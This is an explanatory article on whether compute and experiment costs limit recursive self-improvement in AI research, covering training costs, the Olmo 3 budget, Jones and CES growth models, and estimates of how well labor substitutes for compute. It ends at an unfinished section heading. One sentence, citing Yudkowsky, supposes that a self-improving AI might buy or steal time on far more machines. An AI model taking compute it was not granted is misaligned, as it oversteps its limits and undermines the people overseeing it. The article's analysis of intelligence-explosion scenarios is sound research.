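# Cost limits on recursive self-improvement in AI research

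## What a round of AI self-improvement consists of and costs

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Parts of the loop already run. By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But building a better model also requires testing whether the idea in the code works, which usually means training a model on expensive chips. The chips cost the same whether a person or an AI had the idea, so the cost of these tests might hold the loop back even once AI is good enough to do all of the thinking.

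### How developers train a model

In pretraining, the first of two training stages, a large language model (the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT) predicts each next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely. Researchers track progress by the pretraining loss, which is the model's average error on text it has not seen. They often quote it as perplexity. A model with a perplexity of four is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it had four equally likely candidates. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss can also be compared across years if the test text stays the same. OpenAI has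 published figures for 13 of its models on one fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to these figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since.

The second stage, post-training, turns the raw predictor into an assistant. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, so a low loss alone does not make a good model.

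Both stages use compute, the amount of calculation that chips perform. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, calculate the cost of a run by dividing its FLOP by the number that a chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly rent. Their chip can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at its peak, but they assume that pretraining achieves only 15 to 35% of that. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the low end of the research group Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's GPT-4o, needs about 11 million chip-hours at 25% utilization, which costs about $22 million at $2 an hour. Reinforcement learning costs more per FLOP because its utilization is even lower.

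### One round of research

A round starts with a proposal, such as a different mix of training data, a change to the network's design, or a new way of scoring answers in reinforcement learning. The company pays wages if a researcher has the idea, or for inference compute (compute spent on running a finished model) if an AI does. Proposals are cheap either way. Choosing among them is harder, and the evidence on whether Claude can do it is mixed. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour and asked various models for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's own step 64% of the time in April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

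The next step is writing the code, where AI has saved the most human time. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. The cost of inference offsets some of the savings in labor. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes this as a sign of how much more valuable AI has become to research.

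Researchers next test the idea by training one small model with the change and another without it, then comparing the two. This uses experimental compute, which informs a later model but does not produce its weights. AI agents can set up such trials and interpret the results, and they do it very well when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as speedups of real training. This kind of work now "costs almost nothing in human time", according to Anthropic, but it still requires compute.

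A change that helps a small model may have no effect on a large one or make it worse. So developers repeat the promising trials at several larger sizes, called derisking runs, and fit a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to model size, amount of data and compute. Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve, with each tenfold increase in compute reducing it by roughly the same proportion, and researchers extend the curve to the model size they plan to build. The basic formula is still the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. It covers only pretraining, and Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished.

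An Anthropic project from April 2026 illustrates why developers undertake the larger runs. The company gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

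Changes that survive go into the final training run, which produces the weights of the released model. Training compute, in the strict sense, is the compute used in this run. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, puts the run's duration at about three months for a leading model. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. AI can help keep training running, although the training computation still has to be done on the chips. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of jobs at Anthropic, Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken an engineer two to three days. When the run ends, the new model starts work on proposals for the next one.

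### The bill for Olmo 3

The largest companies do not publish a step-by-step breakdown of what a round costs. The Allen Institute for AI, which releases its models openly, publishes something close to one. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (weights), took 8.34 million hours on H100 chips. The final runs took 1.49 million of those hours. The other 6.85 million, or 82%, went to development: failed runs, trials of data mixtures, searches for good settings, and ablations, which are runs that leave out one ingredient to see whether it mattered. At $2 an hour, the total comes to about $17 million, including about $14 million for development.

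For the institute's earlier models, where the work centered on pretraining, development took only about half. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of stages. Pretraining alone involves one major cycle of trial and error, while Olmo 3 went through at least six, each with its own settings to tune. Development took 68.5% of the chip time in pretraining and more than 91% in every stage of post-training. Reinforcement learning itself also uses a lot of chip time, because the model has to write out its attempts before any program can score them. Olmo 3's reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on average, and the chips that did the training sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for attempts.

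Olmo 3 is small next to a frontier model. Even multiplying the low ends of Epoch AI's two ranges for GPT-4.5 gives 86 million chip-hours for the final run, ten times Olmo 3's total. Bigger spenders also seem to devote most of their research compute to work other than final runs. Denain and Wu put final runs at only 10 to 23% of research compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers. These figures exclude pay, which was around a third of the cost of training a model according to a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If that share still holds, eliminating researchers' pay would leave about two thirds of the cost.

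### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The idea that such a loop could run away is much older than the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

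The argument for recursive self-improvement leaves out a step between designing a better machine and having one, which is that somebody has to build the design and check that it is better. A machine able to design its successor would still need chips to test the design, because machine learning researchers can seldom predict from a description of a change what it will do to a large model. A machine far cleverer than its makers would presumably guess right more often and so need fewer trials. How many fewer is an empirical question, and a good deal of the disagreement about recursive self-improvement depends on the answer.

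*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) restates Good's claim as a question about how much more thinking an AI gets back when it puts its thinking into improving AI. The paper borrows k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. When k is below 1, a reaction dies away. In the first man-made chain reaction, in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky calls the AI case with k below 1 the "intelligence fizzle". In that case, exponentially more computing power yields only linear gains, and people can build smarter AIs but find that they are not worth the cost. In the explosive case, the AI may rewrite its own software, and it may also buy or steal time on far more machines.

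### What could stop the loop, and short of what

A loop of this kind could stall because AI lacks some capability that research requires, such as the judgment to see which problems are worth working on. Progress would then have to wait for people. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic has already seen a mild case of this, with human code review becoming a bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code. The loop could also run into diminishing returns, as the easy ideas run out and each gain takes more work than the last. With a cost limit, by contrast, the AI can do the work and good ideas remain, but the company cannot afford the chip time to tell them from the bad ones.

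More chips would relieve a cost limit but do little for an AI that cannot judge its own results. In practice, nobody can tell from a rising compute bill alone which limit is slowing a company's research, because the bill also rises when good ideas get scarcer and each success takes more trials.

Writers also vary a lot in what they expect the loop to achieve. According to a note from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, some use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI into AI research, while others reserve the term for growth faster than exponential or for systems that improve with no human help. The following terms are more exact.

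- Full automation means that AI does all the work of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues define a related threshold, automatability, at which AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers and at equal cost. An AI researcher that did the same work for ten times the money would not meet it.
- Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips.
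- An intelligence explosion, in the strict sense that Cunningham and colleagues use, means that capabilities go to infinity in a finite time. Forethought uses the phrase more loosely, for feedback that makes AI progress very fast.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI takes over all the research at a company, and the efficiency of its training methods now doubles in six months instead of twelve. If the next doublings take seven months and then eight, the company has full automation without acceleration. If each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, on the same chips, the company has self-sustaining acceleration. An endless series of these shrinking doublings would fit into two years, which is the explosion in the strict sense. The series would break down well before then, if only because a training run takes three months.

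Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws the same distinction in weighing METR's findings about Anthropic. Davidson now expects full automation considerably sooner, but has updated less on whether acceleration would follow. AI labor had roughly doubled the pace of progress without a compute shortage, which counts against the strictest bottleneck views but does not rule out a later one.

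### Lowering the cost of a good idea

The cost of finding a good idea is roughly the cost of a test times the number of tests per success. If a test costs $10,000 and one idea in fifty works, finding a working idea costs about $500,000, not including the cost of confirming it at full scale. A company can make each test cheaper by using smaller models or more efficient code, or by examining the inside of a trained network for signs that a change had its intended effect. Cheaper tests save money only if they identify the same good ideas as the expensive ones.

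The company can also choose its tests better. If one test in ten succeeds instead of one in fifty, the same idea costs $100,000. A more capable AI may help most here, because thinking harder about what to try uses inference compute, not the experimental budget. Failing that, the company can buy more compute. This lets it run more trials at once, for as long as customers and investors will pay, but doesn't reduce the number of trials each idea takes. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

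## Growth models of the loop and when compute stops it

Most of the mathematical work on recursive self-improvement adapts a model that economists built for research in general. The model relates the pace of new ideas to the number of researchers and the stock of existing ideas. The original version does not include chips, and much of the argument about cost limits is over how to add them.

### The Jones model

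The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI by letting A stand for algorithmic efficiency, so that A rises tenfold when a company can reach the same capability with a tenth of the training compute. The usual form is:

Ȧ = θ × L^λ × A^φ

Ȧ is the yearly increase in A, L is research labor, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. At λ = 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to progress twice as fast. The exponent φ captures the effect of past progress on new progress. Better tools raise φ, while running out of easy ideas lowers it.

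φ is an elasticity: when A is 1% higher, Ȧ is φ% higher. If the number of researchers stays the same, there are three possible regimes.

- If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, and progress gradually fizzles out. At φ = 0.5, a fourfold rise in A only doubles the yearly gain, so growth in percentage terms halves.
- If φ is exactly 1, A grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate.
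- If φ is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising with no extra researchers. This is self-sustaining acceleration.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, φ has been well below 1, and steady progress has required more and more researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of software and AI algorithms have found the same pattern, provided no other feedback is present.

### Adding AI to the workforce

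AI supplies another feedback, from better algorithms to more capable models and back to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. Its strength is the product of two elasticities, one for each step, and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes:

φ + (elasticity of capability to A) × (elasticity of Ȧ to capability) > 1

Suppose that φ is 0.4 and that 1% more efficiency raises capability by 2%. The loop then accelerates if 1% more capability raises Ȧ by more than 0.3%. Capability has no natural unit, but the choice of unit doesn't affect this condition, because changing it raises one elasticity and lowers the other by the same factor. In the model's own rough calibration, φ plus the product of the two elasticities is still below the threshold of 1.

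The condition is simplest when AI can do everything a human researcher does. A fixed stock of chips can then run a number of AI researchers proportional to A, so labor grows in step with efficiency and the condition becomes φ + λ > 1. Equivalently, λ/(1 − φ) must exceed 1. In their review *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call this ratio the returns to research effort, or r. They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck emerged, the pace of progress would rise to ten times today's within about a year and a half of full automation.

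That condition may not hold, because elasticities can change as the loop runs. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's compute use by a factor of a thousand, total compute use falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call this sort of episode a growth spurt. A low natural ceiling can also cause one. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. A shortage of experimental compute could weaken the loop in a similar way, because each gain in capability would then produce less progress than the last.

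### Labor and experiments as separate inputs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model this shortage directly. They replace labor in the Jones model with research effort, F, which combines cognitive labor L with experimental compute K. The formula is a standard one in economics, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES production function:

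F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 1 the formula turns into K^γ × L^(1−γ). Above 1, a company short of chips can largely make up for it with more thinking, for example by designing its experiments better. Below 1 it can do so only up to a point.

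For example, when σ is 0.5, the inputs have equal weights and compute is fixed at 1, the formula simplifies to F = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L). As labor grows, 0.5/L shrinks towards zero but the 0.5 from compute doesn't change, so effort approaches but never exceeds 2. Similarly, a company whose chips can finish one experiment a day gets one result a day, however many researchers it has. The following table gives research effort for several values of σ, relative to its level when labor and compute are both 1.

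| σ | Labor × 10 | Labor × 1,000 | Labor × 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,500 | none |

The rows are still fairly similar at ten times the labor. At a thousand times, effort has risen 2-fold at σ = 0.5, 32-fold at σ = 1 and 266-fold at σ = 2. The ceiling also shows up in the core loop. At σ = 0.5, the first 1% increase in labor adds 0.5% to effort. Another 1% adds only 0.09% after labor has grown tenfold, and 0.001% after it has grown a thousandfold.

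Whitfill and Wu then let AI replace human researchers perfectly, hold all chips fixed, and ask when efficiency grows explosively. The answer depends on σ:

- below 1, only if φ > 1;
- at exactly 1, if φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1;
- above 1, if φ + λ > 1.

When σ is above 1, research can eventually proceed on labor alone, and the condition for an explosion is the same as if experiments needed no compute. At σ = 1, extra labor always helps, but only in proportion to its weight. Below 1, effort reaches its ceiling, and the loop depends on φ alone. Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

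Suppose φ = 0.5, λ = 1 and the weights are equal, and AI labor grows in step with efficiency while the chips stay the same. By the time efficiency has improved 1,000-fold, its growth rate is about eight times its initial value if σ = 2, unchanged if σ = 1, and about 6% of its initial value if σ = 0.5.

### The compute-bottleneck objection and the replies to it

Tom Davidson gives the fullest reply to the objection that compute will stop the loop in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). AI can make better use of the chips that experiments need, but only until the experiments are as efficient as they can be. Progress then slows because new ideas get harder to find and each one takes more experiments.

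A more exact version uses estimates of σ from the rest of the economy. Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, that limits AI progress to about six times its present pace, no matter how many AI researchers there are or how clever they get. Davidson reports that economists' estimates generally imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times the present pace.

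Davidson doubts these borrowed numbers for several reasons. Economists find σ hard to measure, and they usually estimate it from cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two. Full automation would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to a forecast with no ceiling. It widens the range of plausible values of σ without making high values more likely than low ones.

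The next reply does support a higher σ. Estimates of σ tend to be higher over long periods, and a value of 1 fits long-run economic growth quite well. Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson argues that fast-thinking AIs could reorganize AI research in days or weeks. Cunningham and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to look for algorithms that make the most of small training runs while their compute keeps growing, but would have a reason if their number of chips were fixed. But a new way of doing research needs testing too. In an afternoon, AI might propose a kind of experiment that uses less compute, and the company would still have to do some large runs to find out whether the results could be trusted.

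To show that labor could in principle replace compute completely, Davidson imagines an unlimited number of AIs doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson concedes that this would never be practical. It also doesn't help much when hardware is fixed, because the AIs would run on chips too, and would use far more of them than the experiment they were simulating.

Economists' estimates also describe what happens when a firm hires more workers, whereas automated researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would make progress if all its employees were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. If that is right, a ceiling of six is too low, because a company could reach it with existing talent. But eight guesses are weak evidence,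 and their median is compatible with a ceiling of 30.

Davidson also argues that low ceilings seem implausible. A maximum below ten times the present pace seems implausible to Davidson, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, because abundant labor could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early, optimize every piece of software and think of better ideas. These judgments come from reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. They may well be right, but Davidson acknowledges that a skeptic who thinks experiments limit the pace will accept a low ceiling.

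The ceiling also depends heavily on the weight γ, which Davidson sets at one half throughout. At σ = 0.83, the ceiling is 32 with half the weight on compute, 1,024 with a quarter, and about 4 with three quarters. So even an exact measurement of σ would not determine the maximum speed.

Davidson's most important reply, in terms of the model, is that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and each experiment takes less compute as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability and twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs to F then double, so F doubles whatever the value of σ. This removes the bottleneck, and the condition for an explosion goes back to φ + λ > 1.

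This works only if experiments on models of a given capability stay informative as the best models improve. A skeptic would say that progress depends on the number of experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu cover this case in a second version of their model. They divide research compute by the compute of a frontier training run, then multiply the result by x, a factor for the ability to extrapolate from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. Better algorithms do not increase the number of these experiments, because they make the experiments and the frontier run more powerful in the same proportion. With fixed chips and a fixed x, the ceiling returns if σ is below 1. To avoid it, x must keep rising, which means that AI would have to learn to predict large runs from smaller and smaller ones.

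Davidson thinks this may be possible and adds a historical argument. Over the past ten years, frontier training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen. If these experiments were a real bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is evidence against the extreme view that extra labor is useless without extra near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because experiments may not have been scarcer than labor for most of the decade. Davidson also gives no count of experiments, and some of the measured progress came from algorithms that help only at scale, so growing training runs may have hidden a slowdown.

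The last reply is that there may be several routes to better AI, and only one of them has to avoid compute-heavy experiments. Developers can improve the scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, or train on data that the models themselves generate. Davidson argues that researchers would move to whichever route made the best use of abundant labor. But to sustain a long acceleration, at least one route that needs little compute has to keep producing gains for a long time. If each such route ran out quickly, the result would be a series of short bursts of growth.

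Davidson concludes that σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would therefore do little to slow the early stages. But in the table above, a thousand times the labor raises research effort 32-fold at σ = 1 and only 10-fold at σ = 0.83, so at the lower value the bottleneck removes about two thirds of the speedup. Ten times the present pace would still be extraordinary. Davidson put the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40%, defining an explosion as a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) within a year on existing hardware.

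More than a year later, Chan and colleagues still describe the evidence on compute as mixed. They say the limited data suggest that an explosion through software alone is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. It is unclear whether experiments do need proportionally more.

### How long each round takes

Chips also limit the loop because training runs take time. In the models described so far, a gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, a company has to build the improved system before using it. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and shows that this time determines whether growth can be explosive in the strict sense of reaching infinity by a particular date.

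If every round of self-improvement takes three months, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite, however large the improvements are. If each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Capability can then pass every level within that time, even if each round adds the same amount.

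The generation time also has to shrink fast enough. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit, and there is no explosion. Ord's general result is that an explosion requires both that the generation times add up to a finite total and that capability grows without bound over the endless series of rounds.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. While they are still shrinking, growth would be faster than exponential. Once they reach a floor, growth could settle into a fast exponential, if each generation still improves the system by the same percentage, and eventually level off as the technology approaches its limits. These limits do not make the loop safe, because even a constant tenfold speedup would, as Ord points out, fit a decade of progress into every year.

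Compute affects where the floor is, because a large training run takes months. Chan and colleagues note that no direct evidence shows how much this would hold back progress. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so AI could keep making them shorter. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cut a 90-day run to nine days, but only for a model no better than the last one. A company that wanted a better model would have to use some of the gain to improve capability, so the run would take longer than nine days.

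Developers can also avoid full retraining by improving the same model repeatedly after pretraining, although Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go. Ord says an AI could redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but the gains would probably run out quickly unless the model itself also improved, because scaffolding is only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher.

### Efficiency and capability

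The Jones model counts research labor in interchangeable units, so enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks and separates progress in capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the output AI gets from each unit of inference compute on those tasks. Human researchers do the remaining tasks.

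The tasks are complements in the main calibration, where σ, a measure of how well one research task can replace another, is 0.61. Whitfill and Wu's σ measures something different. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labor raises research output only about sixfold over what humans could do alone. At 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. Without capability gains, efficiency gains are therefore limited by the tasks humans must still do. Capability gains without efficiency gains fail too, because the company spreads the same amount of AI labor over more tasks.

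An explosion requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double both AI's efficiency and the limit set by the human-only tasks. Tadepalli compares the yearly growth of efficiency with the growth of research staff and estimates that a doubling of research input has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which barely meets the first condition.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of that growth to better software, and assumes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. On these figures, doubling research input raises the human limit about 11-fold.

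The estimates are very uncertain. In a simulation that drew the inputs 200,000 times from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of draws, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency was the weaker side in 80% of draws. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

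This probability does not account for the compute that experiments need. Compute in the model only runs AI researchers, and Tadepalli says that experimental compute "appears nowhere in the model". If research also needed experiments of a fixed size on a fixed supply of chips, and neither people nor AI could substitute for them, the loop would have to meet another condition, and it would fail. On the other hand, the model leaves out explosions driven by AI with far better judgment than any person about which research to pursue. Such an AI might need far fewer experiments.

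Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* and reach a more confident conclusion. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough. But in their model, higher economic output also pays for more research, so the result does not show what would happen on a fixed budget.

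### What growth models cannot settle

The conclusions depend on formulas that nobody has checked in the conditions where they matter. In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, for example, software progress comes from cognitive labor and experimental compute. The simulation holds compute constant and lets labor grow in proportion to the level of the software. Whether such a loop keeps accelerating depends on how well labor can replace compute (the elasticity of substitution, σ), which modelers have to assume. Eth and Davidson's report assumed σ = 1, which Davidson later called probably a bit too high.

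Cunningham and colleagues prefer not to commit to a formula for how people, AI and experiments combine, because it would depend on poorly understood facts about the value of extra intelligence. They suggest measuring the elasticities directly. This would show whether the loop is accelerating now, but not whether the acceleration will continue. In the numerical case above, with φ = 0.5, λ = 1 and equal weights, the total elasticity is exactly 1 at the start for every value of σ, so a company that measured it then would get the same result whether it was heading for explosive growth or a standstill.

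Ord proves more generally that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out growth to infinity without strong assumptions, because the outcome depends on the whole future course of the loop. For example, if monthly growth in some measure of AI rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and continued in that pattern forever, the measure would grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity, even though the first few months would look like the start of an explosion. Ord also points out that models in which A stands for efficiency describe an explosion in the amount of AI labor, which may not make AI better at tasks where the output is hard to score.

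*Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a forum essay, raises the worry that people who study this topic have relied too much on the Jones model. The usual evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from individual products. But when a product becomes hard to improve, firms may replace it with a new one that still has room for improvement. If AI researchers can switch methods in the same way, a φ measured on one method will be too low for the field as a whole.

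More modeling is unlikely to resolve these disagreements. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate's data and assumptions are shakier than most people realize, and that experiments are now the best way to improve them. For example, it is still unclear how large the experiments that research requires must be. When Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from company data, they got a value well above 1 using raw compute as the input, but close to zero using near-frontier experiments.

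## Estimates from company data of whether labor can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu estimated both of their values of σ from the same 27 observations, each covering one company (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek) in one year between 2014 and 2024. Earlier estimates of σ used data from factories and the wider economy, and theirs are the first to use data on frontier AI research. The ideal experiment would give some companies extra chips and others extra staff, then compare their progress. Nobody has run it, so Whitfill and Wu infer σ from how companies responded to changing prices.

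### Inferring σ from prices

A company that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will use more of whichever input gets cheaper. Under the CES formula, σ determines how much more:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

K is experimental compute, L is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. Suppose the price of chips halves while wages stay the same. At σ = 1, the company doubles its compute per employee, and chips' share of the budget stays the same. At σ = 2, it quadruples compute per employee, and chips' share rises. At σ = 0.5, it increases compute per employee by only about 40%, and chips' share falls. With several years of prices and purchases, researchers can estimate σ as the slope of the best-fit line of ln(K/L) against ln(w/r).

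Most of these numbers are not public. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from operations and product staff. This does not bias the estimates if the mix of staff stayed the same, but that is unlikely for OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit lab and became the maker of ChatGPT. They took wages from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and filled most of the gaps with job postings and salary websites. They calculated the price of compute by dividing the hourly rent of the chips each company was probably using by the FLOP those chips can perform in an hour. For training compute, they added up the compute used to train each company's models each year, as listed in Epoch AI's database, and repeated the previous year's figure when a company released no major model.

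Data on experimental compute were the hardest to find. The news outlet The Information reported that in 2024 OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute, so Whitfill and Wu set experimental compute at one third of training compute for every company in every year. They call this their coarsest variable.

### Two estimates from the same data

With raw compute as the input, the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make labor and compute good substitutes. At that value, a company would buy about six times as much compute per employee if chips halved in price relative to wages.

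The other version of the model uses the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can afford, x × K/T, where T is the compute of a frontier training run and x is the factor for extrapolating from smaller runs. The equation becomes:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + (σ − 1) × ln x + constant

The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two estimates differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier runs grew so fast that the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages did. Over the same years, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. This suggests that they were substituting compute for labor if the relevant price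 is that of compute, but that they needed both if it is that of a frontier-scale experiment.

The value of x doesn't affect the estimate as long as it stays constant, because changing it from 1 to 1,000 moves the fitted line up or down without altering its slope. A rising x would matter, because experiments would have needed less compute over time than the model assumes. If x had grown in proportion to frontier runs, the growth in x and T would cancel out. The number of experiments would then be proportional to raw compute, and the frontier-experiment model would become the raw-compute model. So the choice between 2.58 and −0.10 is partly a choice between assuming that extrapolation improved as fast as training runs grew, which was four- to fivefold a year, and assuming that it did not improve at all.

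Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways. The table gives σ for each, with standard errors in brackets.

| Sample or method | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
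| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar in every case, which is too generous for the raw-compute column. Calculating compute prices differently lowers that estimate to 0.89, and compute becomes a bottleneck below 1. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out a value of 1.

A larger problem is that the regressions allow for fixed differences between companies but not for trends that all of them shared. Chips got cheaper throughout the decade. Compute per employee rose too, but partly because researchers had found that bigger models work better and investors were willing to pay for them. The regressions treat the whole increase as a response to price. A related problem is that researchers who become more productive may both earn more and use more compute. In the last row of the table, Whitfill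 and Wu try to correct for this by using only the part of the wage variation that local pay for skilled workers can predict. But local pay also rose over time, so this probably does not remove the shared trend.

The raw-compute version also ignores improvements in algorithms. If an experiment needed less compute every year, the price of an experiment fell faster than the price of compute, and companies were responding to a bigger price change than the regression includes. If algorithmic efficiency improved as fast as compute became cheaper relative to wages, the estimate of 2.58 would correspond to a true σ of about 1.8, which is still above 1.

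### The fixed ratio of experiments to training

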